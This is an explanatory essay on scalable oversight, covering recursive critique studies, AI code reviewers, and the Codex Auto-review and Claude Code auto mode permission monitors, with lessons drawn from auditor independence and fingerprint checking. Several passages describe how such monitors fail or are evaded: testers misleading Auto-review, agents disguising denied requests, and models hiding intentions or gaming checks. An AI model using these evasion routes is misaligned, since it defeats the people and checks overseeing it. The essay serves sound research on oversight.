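If the work is too hard for people to judge, they might still be able to judge a critique of it. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose repeating this step, so that people judge critiques of critiques, in the hope that each level is easier to judge than the last.

The first experiment used 32 people and no AI. Two people answered each multiple-choice question. A critic read both answers, explained what was right or wrong with them, and then gave their own answer. Another person read both answers and two such critiques before answering. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for first answers to 83% for critics, 91% for people who read the critiques, and 94% with one more level of critique.

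Each level uses more people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared the results with majority votes that took about the same effort. In mathematics, a vote among five first answers scored 82%, well below 91%, and a vote among critics scored 87%. Across five subjects, reading critiques scored 0 to 4 points higher than a vote among critics that took similar effort. With 64 questions per subject, even the largest advantage amounts to two or three questions.

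They then gave the same people answers and critiques written by Qwen2.5 models. The questions came from school mathematics exams and a test for students of English, and the models did better on them than the people did. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test and AI model | People alone | AI alone | People reading AI answers | People also reading AI critiques | People also reading AI critiques of critiques |
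|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 44 | 46 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 44 | 63 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, 7B | 34 | 52 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, 72B | 34 | 66 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

People who read two AI answers did better than the AI alone in every test, but by less than two points in the last one. AI critiques helped further in three of the four tests. Another level of critique lowered accuracy in those three and raised it in the fourth. These results give some support to using one level of critique, but almost none to the idea that oversight gets easier with each level.

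The choice of questions also favoured the method. Wen and colleagues left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. On the rest, two answers from the same model would often disagree, which shows the reader that at least one is wrong. The reader would not see this sign of error with a system that makes the same mistake every time.

AI models did poorly at the same task. When Qwen2.5 14B read one right and one wrong answer, it chose correctly 56% of the time, and 52% of the time after two more levels of critique. When both answers were wrong, it found the right answer about 1% of the time.

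Wen and colleagues scored only the final answers, as most oversight experiments do. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should also check whether a judge found the real flaw. Their collection includes arguments that correctly classify a program as right or wrong but misidentify its errors. Finding the real flaw matters more for a critique than for a verdict, because a verdict can keep bad work out of use even when the reason behind it is wrong.

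## Reviewers in use at AI companies

A company can count how often people act on an AI overseer's comments and how often the overseer blocks an action, but not the errors that everyone missed. A reviewer that found only one bug in ten but never raised a false alarm would therefore look excellent in most usage data.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues (2025) describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. It has the critique role and comments on every proposed code change at OpenAI. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day for outside users.

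OpenAI designed an earlier critic, CriticGPT, for simpler tasks. The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code, whereas most earlier tools had access to little more than the changed lines. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. This makes sense because a change that looks fine on its own can break code in another file.

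They want the reviewer to make comments with a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × C_saved − C_check − P(incorrect) × C_false.

C_saved is what people save by learning about a real bug, C_check is the effort of checking the comment, and C_false is the damage from a false alarm.

Suppose a bug would waste 60 minutes if nobody caught it, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. For a bug that would waste ten hours, a 2.5% chance is enough. A typing error that would waste two minutes isn't worth reporting even if the reviewer is certain of it.

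With those numbers, the reviewer should make quite speculative comments about serious bugs. OpenAI prefers precision (the reviewer being right when it comments) because false alarms might drive users away. If that risk made a false alarm as bad as losing three hours, a comment about the 60-minute bug would need a 77% chance of being right. OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs as a result, though users can instruct it to report more.

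Trębacz and colleagues also tested how little computation checking needs. They had the new reviewer look for bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, using different amounts of computation. It found a large share of the serious bugs even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. They argue that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong takes only a few targeted checks.

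The test included only known bugs, so it provides little evidence about the kinds that AI reviewers tend to miss. Performance also fell faster at low budgets on AI-written code than on human-written code. Low-budget checking may therefore work least well on the code that most needs oversight.

In daily use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that oversight of AI-written code hasn't weakened much. The gap could mean that the reviewer is slightly worse at checking AI-written code, or that people are less willing to rework code they didn't write. Neither rate measures bugs in the 64% of Codex's changes that received no comment.

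Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later need bug fixes. This is better evidence, because later fixes can reveal bugs that the reviewer missed. But Trębacz and colleagues give no figures, and improvements in the coding models could have had the same effect.

OpenAI keeps this reviewer separate from the judges it uses to train Codex. If one judge did both jobs, Codex might learn to write overcautious or formulaic code that the judge scores highly, and people would then rely on the same judge to notice the problem. Separation doesn't remove the risk entirely, because the reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, but they can't measure this directly.

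### A test with known errors

Researchers can count a reviewer's misses only if they know which changes are wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches (code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a manual check of the results showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could run code but couldn't see the stricter tests. The table shows the share of wrong patches that each model accepted at two effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

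| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all the reviews, including some at medium effort, the models rejected patches 232 times and were right 205 times, or 88%. They also accepted wrong patches 290 times, missing 59% of them, and a company that tracked only rejections would not see those errors.

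Even the 88% is inflated, because most of the patches in the sample were wrong. By Shen and colleagues' count, about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. At that rate, only about half of the same reviewers' rejections would be right, and their checks would lower the share of wrong patches from 17% to 11%.

These figures may make the reviewers look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test checks behaviour that the original request may not have called for. Without those 32 patches, the data no longer support the claim that extra effort helps.

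Programmers notice that AI reviewers miss things. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), their most common complaint was that AI comments were incomplete, and 54% of respondents said this happened at least half the time.

### Comments that come with a patch

An AI reviewer can attach replacement code to its comment for the author to apply directly. This is close to the revision role, except that the author still decides whether to use the new code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 54,700 AI review comments on open-source Python projects, most of them from GitHub Copilot. People dealt with 75.5% of the comments that included a patch and 64.6% of those that didn't. An earlier study of 16 review tools, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues,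 2025), also found that comments containing code were more likely to lead to changes.

The patch may not have caused the difference. Reviewers can probably write patches more easily for simple problems, which people are more likely to fix anyway. Cynthia and colleagues adjusted for features such as the comment's length and clarity, and comments with a patch still had about 60% higher odds of getting a response. But their statistical model was only slightly better than guessing at predicting which comments people would deal with, so other factors clearly matter.

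"Dealt with" is also a loose measure. It usually means that someone marked the discussion as resolved, which people can do without changing any code. Discussions can also stay unresolved even though developers accepted the AI's advice. Cynthia and colleagues found this in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions they read.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, used a stricter measure across 300 open-source projects. They counted a patch as adopted only if the code became more like the suggestion and the change remained in the merged version. Developers adopted 16.6% of AI patches and 56.5% of human ones. AI reviewers suggested patches in 57% of the discussions they started, compared with 21% for human reviewers, so human reviewers may offer patches mainly when they are confident in them.

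Zhong and colleagues also examined 383 AI patches that people had discussed but not adopted. The patch was wrong in 28.7% of cases. In another 24.0%, developers fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI reviewer's criticism was useful even though its patch wasn't. An adoption rate alone doesn't count that criticism as a success. In 11.2% of cases, someone claimed to have fixed the problem, but Zhong and colleagues found no matching change.

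*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) treats applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and fixing the fault as three different outcomes. Even the stricter adoption rate measures only whether an edit was applied. The adopted AI patches increased the code's length and complexity slightly more than the adopted human patches did, but these measurements don't show which patches worked.

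*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for research on when an AI reviewer should propose a fix and when it should leave the repair to people. An experiment at Meta suggests that the answer depends partly on who sees the fix. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues had people write the review comments and an AI model write patches in response. In a randomised trial, reviews took over 5% longer when the human reviewers could see the patches, because they stopped to check them. When only the code's author saw the patches, the slowdown disappeared.

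Engineers accepted 19.7% of the best model's patches. In an earlier test, it had exactly reproduced the engineer's own patch 68% of the time. The gap is probably this large because the test used only clear review comments with a confirmed fix, while comments in daily work are often vague.

### Approving an agent's actions

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files but can't, for example, use the network. It needs permission to do anything the sandbox blocks. Trębacz and colleagues (2026) describe Auto-review, a second Codex agent that gives or refuses this permission in place of the user, and gives a reason when it refuses.

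Using a separate agent for approvals keeps the decision away from an agent that is under pressure to finish its task. It also makes the approvals easier to test and improve, because OpenAI can measure them without judging the rest of Codex's work.

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use, Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and asked permission for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have been interrupted 720 times instead of 3.

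If Auto-review denies an upload because it would make private data public, the agent can look for a private place to put the data. Auto-review doesn't have to find the safer method, so it can help without being able to do the task. But the snapshot doesn't show how much the reasons help, because it has no comparison with unexplained denials. An agent could also use a reason to disguise the same request, so OpenAI monitors for attempts to game Auto-review and stops the agent after repeated denials.

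The snapshot also can't show how many dangerous requests Auto-review approved. If all seven denials were right, Auto-review would have missed one in eight dangerous requests if one of the 713 approvals was dangerous, and half if seven were.

OpenAI therefore also tested Auto-review on artificial cases. It denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent harmfully went beyond what the user wanted, for example by weakening security settings. Trębacz and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee safety, and that testers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands. Auto-review also checks only requests to leave the sandbox. A model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox.

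Anthropic has a similar system, called auto mode, for its coding agent Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for its two stages. A quick first check, told to block when in doubt, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A second check then reasoned about the actions the first had flagged. With both checks, the system blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones, the same tradeoff between false alarms and misses as with OpenAI's code reviewer.

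The 17% comes from just 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the system recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Auto mode returns a reason only when it blocks something, so a danger it recognised can go unreported when it wrongly allows the action.

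In auto mode, Anthropic hides the working agent's explanations from the overseer so that the agent can't persuade the overseer to approve something. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the system became worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's instructions. The debate experiments, by contrast, gave judges more arguments to consider.

Companies can also plant errors to count how many a reviewer misses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused Claude's requests. At one point, the text of a request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

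The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But Claude Code's ordinary users also refuse only 3% of permission requests, while they reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve. Some of that difference must be because many permission requests are harmless. Still, it may be better to ask people to make a few important decisions than hundreds of small ones.

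### A mathematics system with a verifier and a reviser

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system with three agents. A generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it, and a reviser fixes it. In a Google DeepMind flowchart (2026), the verifier passes correct solutions straight to the output and sends those that need minor fixes to the reviser. The process continues until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches its limit on attempts. If it reaches the limit, Aletheia can report that it has no solution.

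All three agents use the same Gemini model, so the verifier is no weaker than the generator. Feng and colleagues found that a separate checking step let the model find flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

Human experts marked Aletheia's results on problems of increasing difficulty. FirstProof is a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own research. The Erdős problems are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the tests used 700 that a public database listed as unsolved.

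| Problems | Solutions returned | Correct among those marked |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad level | 29 of 30 | 96% |
| PhD-level exercises | Under 60% | Over 82% |
| FirstProof, first run | 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| FirstProof, second run | 6 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 63 of 200 |

The verifier's approval was a much less reliable sign of a correct solution on the Erdős problems. The experts could clearly grade 200 of the solutions it approved. Only 13 solved the problem Erdős intended, and 137 were fundamentally flawed. The other 50 were technically correct but relied on a misreading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. A verifier can miss this kind of misreading even when it correctly confirms that every step of the proof is valid.

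The verifier stopped most failures. Excluding the 12 unclear cases, Aletheia didn't return even a technically correct solution to 625 of the problems. It reported failure on 488 of these, or 78%, and returned a flawed solution to the other 137. Flawed solutions still outnumbered correct ones by two to one because the system could solve so few of the problems. As with resampling, each new attempt at a problem beyond the generator's ability gave the verifier another chance to approve a mistake. The Erdős run used an older and substantially weaker Gemini model than the other tests, so problem difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference.

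It isn't clear how much the reviser contributed. Feng and colleagues gave the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved to Deep Think, another agent built on the same model. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation as Aletheia. But the comparison favours Aletheia, because it leaves out the problems Aletheia failed to solve. It also doesn't show whether repairing a flawed proof worked better than starting again, or how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

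Other mathematics systems now use similar loops of writing, criticism and revision. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two, Danus and Ansatz, which accept intermediate results after a language model has reviewed them. This differs from formal proof checking, in which a program verifies every step. If the reviewing model approves a false result, the system may use it in many later proofs.

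## What human auditing practice shows

Financial auditors examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether investors and lenders can rely on them. They are allowed to point out errors and propose corrections, but generally not to prepare the accounts they judge. The division between checking and doing is different for internal auditors, programmers and fingerprint examiners.

### The self-review threat

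The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an ethics code that professional bodies in many countries adopt. The 2025 edition, which appears in ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), lists five threats to an accountant's judgement. One is the **self-review threat**, the risk that accountants won't properly evaluate their own or their firm's earlier work or judgements when they rely on them in a new task.

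Suppose an accountant values a factory at £10 million and later audits accounts that include this figure. The accountant has already accepted the assumptions behind it, and would have to admit their own mistake if they found one. This can bias the audit even if the accountant is honest and has no financial motive, and the code treats financial interest as a separate threat. Self-preference in AI models can have a similar effect, though it seems to come partly from familiarity with similar text.

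Before an audit firm sells another service to a company it audits, it must ask whether the results could affect the company's accounting records, financial controls or financial statements, and whether the audit team would evaluate or rely on the firm's own judgements. If there is a risk that both answers are yes, the service might create a self-review threat, and the firm can't provide it to a "public interest entity", a category that includes companies listed on a stock exchange.

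IESBA staff explain in *Revised Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2022) that even a remote risk of a firm auditing its own figures counts, however small the sums, because the firm shouldn't decide in advance that the audit won't look at them.

An audit firm can do routine bookkeeping for clients that aren't public interest entities, such as calculating depreciation from asset lifetimes the client has chosen. It must deal with any serious threat to its independence, perhaps by using staff who aren't on the audit team. The board considers no such safeguard sufficient for public interest entities. The code also covers automated bookkeeping, so a firm can't avoid the ban by having software do the work.

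The amount of detail in the advice matters. According to IESBA, an audit firm can generally advise a company on saving money by closing a factory. If the firm also estimates the closure costs for the company's accounts, it creates a self-review threat, because the audit team would then be checking its own firm's estimate.

The same test is useful for AI overseers. If an overseer only reports that a file function opens the wrong folder, it will review little of its own work in the next draft. If it supplied a new path check, it will be judging its own code, and if it rewrote the whole function, almost everything it judges will be its own. The threat therefore grows with how much the overseer contributes, and a very detailed critique can create nearly as much of it as a revision.

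### Bans in the United States and the United Kingdom

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 of the act makes it illegal for an accounting firm to keep a public company's books while auditing it.

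The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has a similar rule. Auditors lose their independence if they maintain a client's accounting records, prepare its financial statements or create the data behind them, unless the audit can reasonably be expected not to cover that work (SEC, 2021). Auditors also can't make management decisions for the client.

The rule also guards against loyalty to the client and financial incentives. The partner leading an audit must step down after five years and stay off it for another five. Audit partners can't earn anything for selling the client other services.

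Sarbanes–Oxley also made auditors report to the company's audit committee, a group of board members, instead of its management, according to the CFA Institute. Auditors must tell the committee about alternative accounting treatments they have discussed with management. They can therefore raise alternatives, but they raise them with committee members who wrote neither the company's accounts nor the alternatives.

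The UK is stricter about what auditors can sell. Under the Financial Reporting Council's Ethical Standard, revised in 2024, auditors of public interest entities can provide only a short list of extra services, most of them required by law or closely related to the audit. Fees for extra services that the law doesn't require can't exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. As ICAEW's *Provision of non-assurance services* notes, UK authorities also decide for themselves which organisations count as public interest entities.

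The American rules on auditor independence are under review. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denied any plan to weaken them. But he said a company's audit committee had complained that it had no choice of auditor, because only the largest firms can audit a big multinational and the rules exclude some of those firms. According to CAQ's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026), any proposal to change the rules will come in 2027 at the earliest.

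AI developers could run into the same shortage. Only a few models may be good enough to check a leading system's work. If developers excluded every model related to the system or involved in the work, the remaining overseers might be independent but too weak to find anything.

### A correction that the auditor proposes

Suppose a manufacturer reports a profit of £2 million for the year to 31 December. Its auditor looks at sales recorded just before the year ended and finds one for £500,000, dated 30 December. The machines, which cost £300,000 to make, didn't leave the warehouse until 4 January, and the contract says that they belong to the manufacturer until they leave. The sale should therefore count towards the following year, and the auditor proposes these changes:

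| Item in the accounts | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Sales | −£500,000 |
| Money owed by customers | −£500,000 |
| Cost of goods sold | −£300,000 |
| Stock | +£300,000 |

Profit falls by £200,000, to £1.8 million.

The proposal arguably meets both parts of the self-review test, because the auditor's figures would go into accounts that the auditor then approves. But the code makes an exception for advice on matters that come up during an audit, including proposed entries like these. The exception applies only if the firm doesn't take over management's responsibilities, which include making and changing entries in the books. The auditor can write out all four changes, but management has to decide whether to make them.

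When the auditor asks management to correct the accounts, someone else considers the correction before it goes in, though the accounts might look the same if the auditor changed them directly. For example, management might produce a signed agreement that gave the customer ownership of the machines in December. The original entry would then be right, and the auditor would withdraw the proposal.

Management might also refuse for no good reason. Under international auditing standards, the auditor then considers whether the uncorrected errors are large enough to influence people who use the accounts. Auditors often start with a threshold of about 5% of profit, which is £100,000 here, so a £200,000 error would probably count. If management still refused to correct it, the auditor would state in its published opinion that the accounts were wrong on this point. An auditor doesn't need the power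 to change the accounts, because companies badly want to avoid such an opinion.

When an assurance client takes related advice from the firm checking it, the code as printed by ACCA requires the client to appoint someone with enough skill and knowledge to oversee the work, though that person doesn't have to be able to do it. For an AI overseer, the nearest equivalent to such advice is a critique with a suggested patch, which works only if someone properly considers the patch.

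A capable overseen system could fill this role well. But if it applies every suggestion automatically, nobody is considering them, and the overseer is in practice revising the work.

### Internal auditors and code reviewers

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, and recommending improvements is a normal part of their job. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), they can recommend a solution, ask managers for a plan, or work one out with them. Managers then carry out the plan, and the auditors check that they have.

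The main restriction on internal auditors is on auditing something they used to run. If an auditor was responsible for an activity in the previous 12 months, the standards presume they can't assess it objectively. For example, someone who managed the payroll until June shouldn't audit it in September. But an internal audit department can advise on payroll controls and audit them later if its head confirms that the advice won't compromise the audit and assigns suitable staff.

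These looser rules for internal auditors are reasonable because internal audit mainly serves the organisation. If internal auditors judge their own advice too leniently, an external auditor may still catch the problem. An AI overseer with the final say has no such backup, so the stricter rules for external auditors are probably a better model for it.

Code review is even looser, since a reviewer often suggests replacement code, the author applies it, and the same reviewer approves the result. Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) studied code review at Microsoft in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*. They asked developers which comments had helped them, then used the answers to build a program that classified 1.5 million review comments as useful or not.

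At Microsoft, a much larger share of reviewers' comments was useful by the end of their first year there than at the start. Reviewers who already knew the files also tended to make more useful comments. The share of useful comments was lower when a change affected many files.

Accountants, by contrast, see long familiarity with a client as a threat, which is why audit partners have to rotate. Familiarity may well have both effects, since people who know a program can find its faults more easily but may be slower to see faults in ideas they contributed. The Microsoft study could detect only the benefit because it counted reviewers' comments, not the problems they overlooked.

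Some software teams separate writing from approval. GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, has an optional setting that requires approval from someone other than the person who made the latest change. If a reviewer adds a fix directly to the author's draft, someone else has to approve it. The team can still use the reviewer's fix, but another person has to spend time checking it. AI overseers could work the same way, and a second overseer would usually be much cheaper than a second programmer.

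### Does selling advice weaken audits?

From February 2001, the SEC required most public companies to disclose how much they paid their auditors for other services. In a 2001 article, the auditing researcher Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and a co-author complained that the SEC was treating large fees as proof of lost independence. The disclosures gave researchers the data to test whether audits were worse when these fees were large.

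Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) collected the first disclosures from about 3,000 companies for *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*. Companies that bought more non-audit services were more likely to just meet or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts. They also had larger "discretionary accruals". Accruals are the part of profit that hasn't yet arrived as cash, and the discretionary part is what a statistical model doesn't predict from figures such as sales and equipment. Managers can increase it with optimistic estimates, so these results suggested that auditors who sold more non-audit services were allowing more of those estimates.

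But companies that are growing quickly or doing badly can have unusual accruals for honest reasons, and they may also need more advice. When Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) adjusted accruals for each company's performance, most of the link with fees disappeared.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) tested this more directly in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* They examined whether auditors of financially troubled companies had warned that the company might not survive. Clients dislike such warnings, so an auditor who feared losing their business might hold back. Auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less likely to give a warning.

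DeFond and colleagues suggest that auditors worry more about lawsuits and their reputation than about losing fees. That is plausible for failing companies, where an auditor who stays silent risks being sued and has little future income to protect. But their finding doesn't show that auditors are equally firm with healthy clients who will buy advice for years.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that didn't. They looked at what the companies paid their auditors for each type of service from 1995 to 2000. Corrections had no significant link with fees for designing financial systems or for internal audit work, two services that Sarbanes–Oxley had since banned auditors from providing to the companies they audit. Companies that paid their auditors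 more for tax services had fewer corrections, while those that paid more for unspecified other services had more.

Auditors may learn things from tax work that help with the audit. A published correction is much better evidence of bad accounts than an unusual accrual, but someone has to find the error first, and a lenient auditor may be less likely to find it.

*A Review of Archival Auditing Research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014) found little evidence that non-audit services generally make audits worse, although investors often seem to believe they do.

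Some later studies looked for harm that might not show up in a client's current fees. In *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) found signs that, before Sarbanes–Oxley, audits were weaker at companies that later bought more non-audit services from their auditor. An auditor may go easy on a client to win work as well as to keep it. In *The Distraction Effect of Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality*, Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021) found evidence that selling other services can distract an audit office from its audits. An AI overseer with a fixed amount of computing power faces a similar tradeoff, since whatever it uses to write alternatives is unavailable for checking.

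However, fees are a poor measure of self-review. A company might pay its auditor millions for advice that never affects the accounts, or a small sum for one valuation that greatly affects them. Companies also choose how much of this work to buy, so those that buy a lot differ from the rest in other ways. And the SEC already restricted bookkeeping by auditors during the period the early studies cover. The research therefore provides very little evidence about auditors who write the accounts they check, which is the case most like an overseer rewriting an output.

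The bans rest more on reasoning and the need for public trust than on measured harm. The ethics code requires auditors to be independent in appearance as well as in fact, so that a well-informed outsider would have no good reason to doubt them. That aim is sensible, but AI developers can't use it to estimate how much an overseer's judgement suffers when the overseer reviews its own work.

### Checking fingerprints without knowing the first answer

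Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a known person's print, and a second examiner often repeats the comparison. The check is blind if the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded.

In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people (six in all), and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same finger.

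No other examiner who saw the same pairs repeated any of the six wrong matches. A blind second check would therefore have caught all six, and most of the wrongly excluded matches. Six is a small number, and the examiners knew they were in a study, so these error rates may not hold in daily work.

A 2004 FBI error shows what can happen when checks aren't blind. The FBI linked a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other FBI examiners who knew of the first conclusion agreed with it, and so did a court-appointed expert. The Spanish police then matched the print to another man. Blind checks might have helped, but perhaps not enough, because the FBI had found Mayfield by searching a huge database, and a search that large can easily turn up a very similar print from the wrong person.

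Experiments on whether knowing an earlier answer influences examiners have had mixed results. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years before, but said it was the pair wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Four of the five no longer called it a match. However, the study was very small and the hint was unusually strong.

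Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) had experts and novices check fingerprints, telling some of them what an earlier examiner had supposedly concluded. The experts who had this information gave fewer definite answers and made fewer mistakes than the other experts. The novices were more likely to follow a wrong conclusion. Inexperienced radiologists were likewise the most easily misled by wrong AI suggestions.

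An overseer that is weaker than the system it checks may, like a novice, be easily swayed if it sees the system's answer first. But if it works out its own answer first, that answer is less likely to be right.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Auditors who do bad work can be sued, fined or barred from the profession. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that American regulators are adding to that pressure. In August the SEC named the head of a new enforcement unit for accounting fraud and auditor misconduct. An AI overseer has no career or savings to lose, so developers can't rely on the deterrent that DeFond and colleagues think keeps auditors honest.

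An AI overseer doesn't earn fees, but training can create a similar incentive. If developers rewarded an overseer whenever the final work included its suggestions, training would push it to suggest unnecessary changes and to approve drafts that included them. Developers could avoid this by rewarding it for finding real flaws, whoever repairs them.

AI has one clear advantage over human auditors, which is that a developer can give the final judgement to a fresh copy of the overseer that has no record of the earlier suggestions. Human colleagues remember who gave the advice and share in the firm's profits, so the ethics code treats work by anyone in the firm as the firm's own. OpenAI's Auto-review already keeps approval separate from the work. But a fresh copy has the same blind spots as the original, so independence also requires a model that makes different mistakes.

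Developers can also test whether an AI overseer is more lenient toward work it helped write, something accountants mostly have to assume about auditors. They could take two sets of equally faulty drafts, one patched by the overseer and the other by a different model, and compare how many the overseer accepts from each. Repeating the test with a copy of the overseer that doesn't remember making the patches would show how much of any difference comes from memory and how much from shared blind spots. Audit firms can't be tested this cleanly, because people remember what they wrote and companies choose their own advisers.

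The difference in ability is harder to deal with. Auditors usually understand accounting about as well as the people whose work they check. When they need to value something unusual, such as an oil field, they can bring in a specialist. IESBA has new rules on using outside experts, most of which take effect on 15 December 2026. An overseer of the most capable AI system available may have no stronger expert to consult.

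Auditors also rely heavily on evidence that the client doesn't control. They ask banks to confirm balances directly, and they visit warehouses to count stock. An auditor can notice that a warehouse is empty without being cleverer than the client. An AI overseer that can run tests or look up records has a similar advantage, but one that only reads a stronger system's explanation does not.

Even with these powers, auditors can miss a deliberate deception. In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion listed in its accounts probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. EY was a separate firm with plenty of trained accountants, and it could have asked a bank to confirm that the money was there. An overseer far less capable than the system it checks would probably find a well-planned deception even harder to catch.
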